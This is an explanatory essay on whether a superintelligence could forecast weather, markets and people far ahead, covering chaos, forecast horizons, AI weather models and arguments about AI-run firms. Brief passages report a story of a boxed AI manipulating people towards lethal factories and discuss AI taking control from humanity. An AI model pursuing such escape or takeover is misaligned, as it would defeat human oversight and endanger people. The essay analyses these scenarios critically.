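# Whether a superintelligence could predict human behaviour and markets far ahead, and what that means for the intelligence explosion

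## What the dispute is about

Laplace's intelligence is a hypothetical mind that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814. It knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and it has the capacity to calculate the whole future and past from them. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue about how closely a machine far more intelligent than any human could approach it. Some hold that no mind could predict weather, markets or people beyond a fairly short time, and that this limits what such a machine could do. Others answer that a machine could outdo humans at most of what matters without predicting very far ahead.

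Laplace argued in his *Essay on probabilities* that every event has a cause, so the present state of the universe is the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next one. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the two seem different only because of human ignorance. To the intelligence he imagined, "nothing would be uncertain". He thought the human mind had produced a feeble likeness of this intelligence in astronomy but would always remain infinitely far from it.

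Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give three reasons why some readers picture a very advanced AI as nearly omniscient. It would be suspicious if humans happened to be near the maximum possible intelligence. AI systems already beat people at some tasks. And if the world is as regular as Laplace supposed, a clever enough agent could exploit that regularity in any domain. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), an AI Impacts page by the same two researchers, describes the sort of story that results. Someone talks to an AI sealed in a box, and its remark changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends in tiny factories that could kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call such a plan ridiculous because it would depend at some point on something no mind can predict.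 They also admit that they know the story only by word of mouth and that few people's worries about AI rest on it.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala notes that Bostrom allowed for several ways a machine could reach this level. It could think faster than people, consist of many smaller minds whose joint performance exceeds that of anything that exists, or think in a better way.

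Heninger and Johnson use "superintelligence" for something more extreme, a mind whose cognitive ability, memory and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. They have a good reason, since no lesser machine can do what that mind cannot. But proving that even this mind cannot forecast some event would not rule out a much weaker machine that is still far better than people at most things, which is all that Bostrom's definition requires.

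The mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage.

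In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad states the thesis more exactly in order to argue against it. In his version, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future.

### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of prediction and superintelligence tend to run together three claims:

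- A superintelligence could predict people and markets far ahead.
- An intelligence explosion can happen.
- The machines that came out of it would outcompete humans.

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), the computer scientist Curry Guinn starts from the idea of successive generations of machines improving on themselves. He argues that exponential gains in computing power produce only modest gains in foresight, and concludes that superintelligent machines may be barely more capable than people, if at all. He connects foresight to general capability by defining greater intelligence as being better at predicting the future, anticipating how one's own actions may change it, and choosing the actions more likely to achieve one's goals.

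Sotala also treats intelligence as a kind of prediction, but he requires only that the agent learn, from small amounts of data, which of its available actions best further its goals. A driver can know that braking is better than not braking without knowing where the other cars will be in an hour. On this reading, an agent may be very intelligent even if it can predict only a short way ahead, provided that is enough to rank its options.

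An intelligence explosion could happen among machines that cannot predict far ahead. Suppose an AI system rewrites the program that trains its successor. It can run the new version, measure the result, and keep whichever version did better. The system needs some sense of which changes are worth trying, but it does not need to forecast next year's share prices or a particular voter's behaviour. Thorstad doubts that a long series of such steps would accelerate, but his reasons do not involve chaos or forecasting. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, and that advocates of the intelligence explosion thesis have not shown why machine intelligence would be an exception.

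Machines could also outcompete humans without long foresight. In Guinn's own example, a machine that can predict the stock market five seconds sooner than its rivals can dominate trading, even if it cannot predict next month's prices. Guinn takes this as a reason to expect machines to replace many workers, but he thinks they are unlikely to outwit humanity as a whole, since people could turn other machines against them.

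An intelligence explosion also does not by itself determine whether humans or machines prevail. Good's condition that the machine be docile already allowed for machines that far exceed human intelligence and still serve human purposes.

### Where forecasting errors come from

Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, and had unlimited power to calculate. Real forecasters have imperfect knowledge and limited computing power, so Sotala traces the errors in long-term predictions to uncertain data, uncertain models and limited computing time. A fourth source is the error that would remain even if a forecaster had done everything possible about the other three.

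Greater intelligence helps most obviously when a forecast is limited by a wrong model or too little computation. Laplace's example of a successful forecast shows both. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then used a fuller model, which included the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, and did far more arithmetic than Halley. After what Laplace calls immense calculations, Clairaut predicted that the comet would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759, and Laplace counted the observed return as confirmation. A superintelligence would presumably improve further on both the model and the computation, but only within limits. Heninger and Johnson point out that a theory deserves trust only in the conditions where someone has tested it. Sotala attributes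 to earlier sceptics the view that in some problems the possibilities multiply so fast that each further step ahead requires exponentially more resources.

Missing data is harder to overcome. A more intelligent forecaster can learn more from the same observations, design more precise instruments and choose better places to put them, but it cannot deduce a measurement that nobody has taken and that no other evidence reveals. Sotala notes that weather forecasters have few observations relative to the number of ways the atmosphere can vary. Someone predicting what a stranger will decide next spring is in a worse position, since the stranger may not have started thinking about the decision.

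Irreducible error is the forecasting error that remains however good the forecaster is, given the information that anyone in the forecaster's position could obtain. It depends on that position, because an accountant inside a company can remove uncertainty about its earnings that no outsider can. Heninger and Johnson name thermal noise and quantum effects at very small scales as sources of error that nobody can remove. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a basic result of quantum mechanics, no one can determine both the position and the velocity of a particle exactly. Errors of this size would be harmless if they stayed small, but in chaotic systems small errors grow exponentially with time.

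The forecast horizon is the time ahead beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average or base rate, because accumulated error has overwhelmed what the forecaster knew about the present. Heninger and Johnson put it at about ten days for weather simulations, after which a place's historical climate records are a better guide. Different questions about the same system can have different horizons. In January, anyone in London can predict that July will be warmer, but not whether it will rain on a given July afternoon. Heninger and Johnson say that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when their exact course is not, but that in messier systems the statistics can also shift unpredictably.

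### Headroom: tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball

How much a superintelligence would gain at a task depends on the task's headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. AI Impacts illustrates this with games. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw and no mind could do better. Chess has a great deal, since the best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997, which means human champions were well short of the best possible play.

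Pinball has little headroom for a different reason. The task of planning where the ball will go is so hard that every mind soon fails at it. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* shows this with a simplified game in which a ball bounces without friction among three round disks, and the player tries to keep it there for as long as possible. Take two shots that travel side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

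2*L* / *R* × *d*,

where *L* is the gap between the disks and *R* is the radius of a disk. With a gap of 5 centimetres and a radius of 2 centimetres, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An initial error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) therefore grows after 12 bounces to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one shot could hit the disk dead centre while the other missed it altogether.

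Nobody can aim or measure the ball much more precisely than that. Measuring its position more exactly would make its velocity less certain, by Heisenberg's principle, and the path would become unpredictable after a similar number of bounces. AI Impacts allows that a superintelligence with better cameras and more precise machining might predict the path better than people can after 8 bounces. Past 12 bounces, its predictions would be no better than theirs.

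Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. A machine could do the same, perhaps with faster reactions. So although there is a low limit on how well anyone can predict the ball, the limit on scoring points may be much higher. Anyone who argues that unpredictability would make a machine weak has to say whether a real task is more like predicting the ball or scoring points, and the answer will differ between, for example, running a company and guessing its share price in ten years.

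The games also show a problem with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. No intellect can greatly outperform humans at a task with no headroom, so if most domains of interest were like tic-tac-toe or predicting a pinball's path, nothing could qualify as a superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks have ample headroom and claim only that some important ones do not. Their leading candidate is predicting the behavior of the human brain.

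### The positions

The writers here disagree about how close people already are to the limit of what can be predicted, and about how much of what people compete for depends on predicting beyond the forecast horizon. None of them argues that a machine could match Laplace's intelligence.

Heninger and Johnson hold that chaos limits forecasting for every mind, so added intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever success depends on a long forecast. Guinn takes the same position more sweepingly. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose 2022 essay AI Impacts summarises, hold that superior calculation helps mainly with short-term goals, so people equipped with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence over the long term. Sotala and *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reply that limits on prediction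 are real but give no reason to think humans are near them. The post adds that a machine could sometimes control what it cannot predict.

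## The argument from chaos, and what weather forecasting shows

Sotala traces the argument that an unpredictable world limits intelligence to two AI researchers, Monica Anderson in 2010 and Neil Lawrence in 2016. In his summary of their view, extra intelligence brings only limited benefit past a certain point, because noise builds up as any model of the world runs forward, and predicting further ahead takes exponentially more resources.

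The argument is strongest if we suppose that the machine knows the correct laws of nature, never reasons badly and has unlimited computing power. Its forecasts still have to start from measurements, and measurements contain errors. In a chaotic system those errors grow exponentially, so the machine has to multiply its precision each time it extends its forecast by the same amount. Physics also sets a minimum size for some errors, and once the machine reaches that minimum, it can't extend its forecast any further. An agent chooses its actions by predicting their results, so if its predictions stop improving, it seems that its choices must stop improving too.

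Guinn's 2020 conference paper, *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, and the 2023 essay by Heninger and Johnson both rely on this reasoning. They use the same mathematics but reach different conclusions about how much it proves.

### How a small error sets the horizon

Take two copies of a chaotic system that start a tiny distance *d* apart. On average, the distance between them after a time *t* is

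*d* × e^(λ*t*),

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. One copy can stand for the real system and the other for the forecaster's model of it, so that *d* is the error in the first measurement. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, which might be 50 kilometres for the path of a storm. If *D* is that tolerance, the forecast fails at the time *T* when *d* × e^(λ*T*) = *D*. Solving for *T* gives the horizon:

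*T* = (1/λ) × ln(*D* / *d*).

Because of the logarithm, dividing the measurement error by ten adds about 2.3/λ to the horizon, however good the measurement already was. To double the horizon, the forecaster has to square the ratio of *D* to *d*. For example, an error of a thousandth of the tolerance would have to shrink to a millionth.

The formula also shows how much the range of prediction depends on λ. Planetary orbits are chaotic too, but errors in them take millions of years to multiply, so astronomers can predict the dates of eclipses centuries ahead.

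Guinn illustrates the rule with an equation that produces each value of *x* from the one before it:

*x*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − 1)² − 1.9.

He treats *x* as the position of an object in metres and *t* as the time in seconds. An object that starts at 0.5 jumps to −1.65, then to about 0.82, then to about −1.22, and never settles into a repeating pattern. If the forecaster has the position wrong by *d*, the error one step later is about 2*x* × *d*, because (*x* + *d*)² − *x*² = 2*xd* + *d*² and *d*² is negligible. The error more than triples when the object is near −1.9 and shrinks when the object is near zero, but over many steps it grows.

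Guinn began with an error of one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom) and counted the steps until the forecast was wrong by more than 50%. That took 49 steps. With an error a million times smaller, it took 74. These two results are enough to work out the Lyapunov exponent:

λ = ln(1,000,000) / (74 − 49) ≈ 13.8 / 25 ≈ 0.55 per step.

An error therefore grows by a factor of about 1.7 in an average step, and each extra decimal place of precision adds about four steps to the horizon. Guinn then reduced the error to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which he says no measurement is possible. The horizon grew to only about 154 steps, 3.14 times as long as at one ångström, which is almost the same as the formula gives.

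He got a similar result for three bodies that move under one another's gravity. An error of one ångström allowed a forecast of 1,865 seconds, about half an hour. Cutting the error to 10⁻³⁵ metres lengthened the forecast to 10,394 seconds, just under three hours.

### How soon physics sets the limit

Guinn's longest horizons are generous, because they assume measurements accurate to the Planck length, and no real instrument comes close to that. The pinball game in Heninger (2023) starts with a more realistic error, the size of an atom. The error grows fivefold at each bounce, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of ln 5 (about 1.6) per bounce, and the ball's path becomes unpredictable after 12 bounces.

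Even a machine that understood quantum mechanics perfectly would face this problem. Heninger treats the ball as a wave packet, a wave concentrated around one position and one velocity. The centre of the packet follows the path that ordinary geometry predicts, but the packet's width grows at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. After 12 collisions the packet is several centimetres wide, and after another one or two it covers the whole table. The ball then has some chance of being almost anywhere on the table. Heninger thinks even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict where it will actually turn up.

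Heninger's figure of 12 bounces is too low if Heisenberg's principle is the only obstacle. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the principle would allow a starting error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. But that improvement adds only ln(10⁷) / ln 5, or about 10 bounces, for a total of 22. In a real machine, vibration and the roughness of the metal would ruin the forecast long before the 22nd bounce.

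### Chess and the multiplying of possibilities

Guinn also argues that planning gets harder because each possible action leads to several others, so the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. A chess program faces this problem whenever it looks another move ahead.

To measure the effect, Guinn had the chess program Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopped each game after 20 moves. Stockfish searched for the best next move from each position, with a limit on how many positions it could examine. He compared its choice with the three best moves from a much longer search, which examined 2³⁴ positions (about 17 billion) and took around four hours. The program was as likely to find one of those three moves after examining 2²³ positions (about 8 million) as after 2³⁰ (about a billion). Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling of the search changed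 the chosen move only 5% of the time.

These diminishing returns come from running one program for longer. The experiment used Stockfish's own judgement after a long search as its standard, so it could not detect a mistake that Stockfish makes at every depth. Guinn also reports that AlphaZero, a neural network program from the AI company DeepMind, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. Much better play than Stockfish's must therefore have been possible, and longer searches were slow to reach it.

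Guinn replies that neural networks plateau too. Their learning curves flatten as training goes on, and in one study of image recognition, adding more layers eventually made the network worse. This is evidence about a particular design trained on a particular set of data. An intelligence explosion would involve changing the design, which is how AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish.

### Two conclusions from the same mathematics

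Guinn, who concludes that superintelligent machines may be barely more capable than people, writes that accurate predictions of events on the human scale "beyond a few minutes, hours or days, may be theoretically impossible". This is wrong as a general claim, since people reliably predict tides and eclipses much further ahead. It is plausible only for events that depend on the detailed state of a quickly changing chaotic system.

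Heninger and Johnson make a much weaker claim, that intelligence brings diminishing returns in dealing with chaotic systems. They concede that the proof is hard to extend beyond simple examples, because most systems people care about are much messier than a pinball table. They treat how much chaos limits prediction as an open question even for the human brain.

Their version is easier to defend. It also means we have to work out the size of the effect case by case, and weather is the case with the most evidence.

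### Why the weather has a horizon

Weather forecasters have advantages that other forecasters lack. They know the physics of the atmosphere, they make the same kind of forecast every day and they soon find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a 1992 study by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists weather forecasters among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those who perform badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to the quality of the feedback each group gets.

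Weather forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily over the years, and Heninger and Johnson observe that the improvement looks linear. They guess that this is because exponentially more computing power has gone into a problem that gets exponentially harder. One would expect this pattern from the horizon formula.

The formula alone, though, sets no final limit, because a forecaster who could keep adding decimal places could extend the horizon indefinitely, though slowly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may not allow this. In a fluid that moves on many scales at once, the horizon can be finite however small the initial error is, unless it is zero.

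The reason is that small motions change faster than large ones. A gust lasts for seconds, a thunderstorm for an hour or so and a large storm system for days. Errors grow fastest in the smallest motions, and soon the forecast of those is no better than a guess. They then spoil the forecast of slightly larger motions, which spoil the forecast of larger ones still. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from large storms to the weather of a whole continent, four days to reach large storms from the next scale down, two days to reach that scale from the one below, and so on. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …, which never exceeds 16 days. A forecaster who learns to measure one scale finer gains a day, then half a day, then six hours, and can never gain more than 16 days altogether. (The real numbers are different, but they shrink in the same way.)

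The difference from Guinn's equation is in how fast a tiny error grows. In his equation, tiny errors and slightly larger ones grow at the same average rate. In Lorenz's fluid, smaller errors grow faster. Suppose that an error of size *d* grows at the rate *a* × *d*^(−β), where *a* and β are positive constants. The time it takes to reach the tolerance *D* is then

*T* = (*D*^β − *d*^β) / (*a*β).

As *d* shrinks towards zero, *T* approaches a fixed limit of *D*^β / (*a*β), whereas under the logarithmic rule it would keep rising. In a 2019 paper that Guinn cites, Brisch and Kantz proposed that power-law growth of this kind is why weather forecasts have a finite horizon.

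Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call Lorenz's result the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. They demonstrate it in ICON, a weather model that calculates the motion of the air from physical equations. Differences between forecasts that started from almost identical states grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Larger initial differences grew exponentially over several days, at a rate that did not depend on their initial size. So the logarithmic rule applies to fairly large errors, and as errors get smaller, further improvements in measurement extend the forecast by less and less.

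Estimates of the final limit on weather forecasting are close to two weeks. Guinn gives 15 to 16 days for local forecasts, citing Brisch and Kantz and a 2019 study of midlatitude weather by Zhang and colleagues. No amount of data or precision would raise this limit, and he points out that it would apply to every intelligent being.

That figure allows a rough estimate of how much forecasts could still improve. Meteorologists often test a forecast by how well it predicts departures from the normal pressure pattern about five kilometres up, and count it as skilful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures stays above 0.6. By this test, the better AI models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran were skilful for a little over nine days. If the limit is 15 or 16 days, a perfect forecaster could predict the weather about two-thirds further ahead than those models. The comparison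 is loose, because the studies behind the limit may not have measured skill in the same way. Still, it suggests that a superintelligence could make very valuable weather forecasts but could not tell anyone whether it will rain on a particular day next spring.

### AI weather models and the missing butterfly

Since the early 2020s, neural networks have changed weather forecasting. Such a network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state roughly 6 to 24 hours later. It learns from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the best networks now beat the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures and use orders of magnitude less computing power.

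Many experts, including Lorenz, had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone. One estimate was that this would require about 10³⁰ years of data, but the networks needed only 40. They have not passed the two-week limit in ordinary use, so their success does not refute it. But the size of the error in that estimate is a reason to be cautious about theoretical limits on what an intelligent system can learn.

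The meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig found that AI weather models do not reproduce the butterfly effect. When two forecasts start from almost identical states, the difference between them grows at the same slow exponential rate, however small it is at the start. In a physics-based model, the forecasts would diverge sharply within a day or two. Selz and Craig later found the same thing in AI models of very different designs.

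Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation is that the networks learn from data that leaves out small, fast motions, because no record of the world's weather contains every gust. A network therefore learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions themselves, which avoids the errors that would come from trying to follow each one.

They tested this on a much simpler system that Lorenz designed, which has 8 slow variables to represent large-scale weather and 256 fast variables to represent small-scale weather. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data from the system that varied in completeness. The networks trained on only the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. In these networks, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about an eighth of its true value. The networks trained on the complete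 data showed something very like the butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

A test on real weather gave a similar result. Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, has four networks, which step forward by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour network's forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, small differences grew rapidly, and its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Part of this loss might come from the 1-hour network feeding its output back into itself 24 times as often, since each pass can add mistakes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network shows the real butterfly effect, because even hourly data leaves out a great deal.

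These results suggest that a superintelligence might not always forecast better by simulating the world in finer detail. Predictions of large-scale weather can be more accurate when a model leaves out detail than when it includes it badly. This improvement came from choosing well what to model and required no better measurements. Guinn's experiments could not show such an improvement, because he gave the forecaster the exact equation at the outset and varied only the precision of the starting point.

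These networks do not reproduce the butterfly effect, which is supposed to limit forecasts, so the slow growth of errors inside them is not enough to establish the true limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once because tiny errors grow very quickly, so a network can evidently be good at its task while behaving quite unlike the atmosphere.

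### Forecasts that stay accurate for a month

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, another AI weather model, to make two forecasts for every day of 2020. Before each forecast, they adjusted the starting state of the atmosphere to make the result as accurate as possible. On average, this cut the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained skilful for more than 30 days.

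The adjustment depends on knowing what weather followed. With a neural network, the researchers can calculate how each small change in the starting state would alter the final forecast. They can compare a forecast with the weather that followed, work backwards to find a better starting state, and repeat. Nobody can do this for next month's weather, because it hasn't happened yet. Vonich and Hakim say they have shown that there are starting states that produce good long forecasts, and they leave open for future research whether anyone could identify them in real time.

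Even the claim about existence needs care. In a chaotic model, small changes to the starting state lead to very different outcomes, so a search through many such changes has a good chance of finding one that produces the known outcome. The new starting state might be closer to the truth than the original, or it might be wrong in a way that happens to cancel out GraphCast's own errors.

Vonich and Hakim checked for this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments had only corrected measurement errors, a different model should have benefited about as much. Pangu-Weather's errors fell by at most 21%, about four days into the forecast. They conclude that the adjustments corrected some real errors in the starting data and some errors peculiar to GraphCast. The difference between 21% and 86% suggests that the second kind was a large part of the gain, but the two models differ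 in too many ways to work out the exact share.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) calculates similar adjustments over periods of up to 32 days, using a small version of GraphCast that divides the globe into squares one degree of latitude and longitude across, or about 110 kilometres from north to south. This version cannot represent thunderstorms or other motions of that size, so the paper limits its findings to weather systems on the scale of a large storm or the whole planet. Lorenz argued that the errors which ruin a forecast begin in the small motions, so skilful forecasts for a month in a model without them do not show that the real atmosphere could be predicted as far ahead.

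*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a more favourable reading. It argues that the two-week limit applies to predicting the full state of the atmosphere, and that the past affects some large patterns for longer, such as planet-sized waves in the wind and the condition of the stratosphere, the layer above most weather. On this reading, the adjustments make the forecast follow those slow patterns and remove the kinds of error that would grow fastest. This interpretation of Vonich and Hakim's results does not provide a way to find the right starting state beforehand. If it is correct, though, a better forecaster might one day predict the broad pattern of the weather three or four weeks ahead, but would still be unable to predict where a thunderstorm will break out.

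### What stays predictable past the horizon

Beyond the horizon, a forecaster still knows that *x* in Guinn's equation always lies between −2 and 2. Anyone can find this range by watching for a while, and measuring the starting position more exactly barely narrows it.

Weather has much richer regularities. The seasons come from the Earth's tilt and its orbit around the sun, so gusts of wind don't affect them. Slow changes in ocean temperature alter the chances of a wet or dry season months ahead. AI models are starting to make seasonal forecasts and climate projections, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the early results as promising. They also report that the models have trouble with extremes that have no precedent in the data. A forecaster who learns only from the past can be badly wrong about an exceptional year, even with a good understanding of ordinary ones.

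Long-run statistics are a poor guide when they drift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson say they can also fail when a system can settle into one of several quite different patterns of behaviour, depending on how it starts. They add that even such systems sometimes have regularities, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. A superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed, but it could not recover the detail that chaos has destroyed.

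How much this matters depends on what the forecaster wants to know. An insurance company can set prices if it knows how often hurricanes strike a coast, without knowing the date of each one. But someone planning an outdoor wedding needs to know the weather on a particular day.

### From one system's horizon to general capability

A LessWrong commenter objected that the title of Heninger and Johnson's essay is about omniscience, while its first paragraph is about how much room there is for improvement on human ability. Omniscience of the kind Laplace imagined is impossible if even one pinball table is unpredictable. But there is little room for improvement on human ability only if people are already near the limit in most of the tasks that matter.

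The horizon formula cannot establish that, because it describes one system at a time. We cannot infer from the atmosphere's two-week forecast horizon how well a machine could write software or design a drug. Proving a theorem does not require forecasting any chaotic system. Even when a task involves chaos, predicting the system's exact state may be unnecessary, since engineers can sometimes control a chaotic system they cannot forecast far ahead.

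Guinn defines intelligence in terms of foresight and the choices based on it. But his chaos experiments measure only how many seconds pass before a forecast goes wrong, in a system that the agent observes but does not affect. To support his conclusion, he would need to show that the agent's choices improve as slowly as its forecast horizon grows. The chess experiment comes closer because it tests choices, but it covers only one program in one game.

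Guinn's experiments with chaos also compare a well-equipped forecaster only with one that has even better instruments. They leave out the most important comparison, which is between an unaided person and a machine. No unaided person could carry his equation forward 49 steps with ten-digit precision, but any cheap computer can do it in an instant. Further precision may help very little at that point, but the machine is already far ahead of the person.

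Guinn concedes that small advantages can win. He estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent just 5% of the time (two moves in a 40-move game), and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. He also says that people would prefer an accountant who can find 3% more in tax savings, and that a machine would not have to be a thousand times smarter than a worker to take the worker's job. He uses these examples to explain why machines only modestly better than people would still be a concern. But they also undermine his use of the horizon to measure what a machine could do, because the size of an advantage in a contest can be a poor guide to the size of its effects.

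## The argument that people with AI tools are already near the limit of long-range judgement

A superintelligence that competed with people would face people who also had AI. Barak and Edelman base their argument on this in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI that can carry out plans lasting years. But they doubt that such an AI would have a large advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks.

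Barak and Edelman call companies and countries "chaotic" loosely, to mean that small differences can have large effects and that outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict. They do not claim that a company meets the mathematical definition of chaos, and their argument does not require it.

### Two competing firms

Barak and Edelman classify goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge, writing a program and winning a chess game are short-term goals, because people can assess the finished work itself. Raising a company's market value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that a strategy is good until the company has tried it. By this definition, an AI that drives a car or trades shares is still a short-term system.

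They then imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. For AI to take control from humanity, the all-AI firm would have to beat not only today's companies but also the first firm, in which people make the main decisions and AI does much of the work.

In what Barak and Edelman call the "AI advisor" model, the AI simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something the executive can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In their "AI CEO" model, the AI chooses an entire strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company follows it to the end. They compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply. The only full explanation would be a vast tree of moves and countermoves,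 so the company would have to trust the AI blindly.

They see little or no evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games, and argue that the real world is too unpredictable for plans with so many branches. They also consider an AI whose superhuman intuition lets it make excellent long-term decisions it cannot explain. They can't rule this out, but find no support for it in the successes of deep learning.

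The AI CEO in this comparison has the unusually difficult job of planning ten years move by move. Human executives don't do this, and an AI running a company wouldn't have to either. It could make the same kinds of decisions they do, with more information and less delay. If it did better, the gain would come from many ordinary decisions, the kind of work at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

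The comparison also assumes that an adviser can explain its best ideas. Barak and Edelman defend this with a principle from computer science, that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Physicists needed centuries to discover quantum mechanics, but students now learn it in a few years. If good business strategies are also easier to check and learn than to find, the human-led firm can adopt whatever its AI discovers. But if some depend on thousands of small judgements that no one has time to check, the all-AI firm has an advantage that the human-led firm cannot copy.

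### The curve of predictability

Barak and Edelman expect AI to help most with medium-term goals. They sketch a curve of how much skill the best possible forecast requires at each distance into the future. The curve rises at first, because forecasting further ahead takes more data and better analysis. It falls past the forecast horizon, where the best possible forecast is a simple rule that anyone with moderate skill can apply, such as assuming that growth will return to its long-run average.

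Weather forecasting fits this description well, and Barak and Edelman say economic forecasting seems to fit it too. They also cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies superforecasters, people who have reliably forecast world events more accurately than other forecasters in scored tournaments. Tetlock advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between, where effort makes the most difference.

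AI Impacts accepts part of this reasoning but argues that the ability needed for the best possible performance does not have to fall as the horizon lengthens. The best forecast of a distant event may use only rules of thumb, but finding the right rules and knowing when to apply them can be very difficult. Longer horizons instead reduce the marginal benefit of intelligence, which is the improvement that each further increase brings.

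Suppose a simple rule correctly answers a certain kind of ten-year question 55% of the time, and the best possible forecaster would be right 60% of the time. Reaching 60% might take an extraordinary mind, and the extra five percentage points could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the stakes. On the original curve, an ordinary person would already be right 60% of the time.

AI Impacts also points out that a horizon in years is a poor measure of difficulty unless it is adjusted for how chaotic or complex the system is. People with a ten-year plan to build a railway can predict far more of what will happen than people with a ten-year plan to win elections.

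### What Swedish army tests show about leaders

Barak and Edelman support their view with data on who gets which jobs. Sweden used to test almost all young men for military service, usually at 18. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched the results to the men's later occupations. The army scored general intelligence from 1 to 9, with 5 in the middle and each point worth half a standard deviation. Its psychologists also interviewed men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score, based on traits such as maturity, perseverance, initiative and emotional stability.

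| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |

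Barak and Edelman used only the cognitive scores. They classed chief executives, mayors and members of parliament as longer-range decision-makers, and noted that these groups score lower than doctors and lawyers, although the heads of large firms earned about three times as much as doctors. They argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, but about a fifth of men score higher than the average head of a large firm.

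Doctors and heads of large firms differ by 0.7 points, or roughly five IQ points. Barak and Edelman count a decision as longer-range if it involves more people as well as more time, so running a large firm should be a longer-range job than running a small one. Under their theory, it should then depend less on intelligence, but the heads of the largest firms in the table score considerably higher than the heads of the smallest, by 0.9 points.

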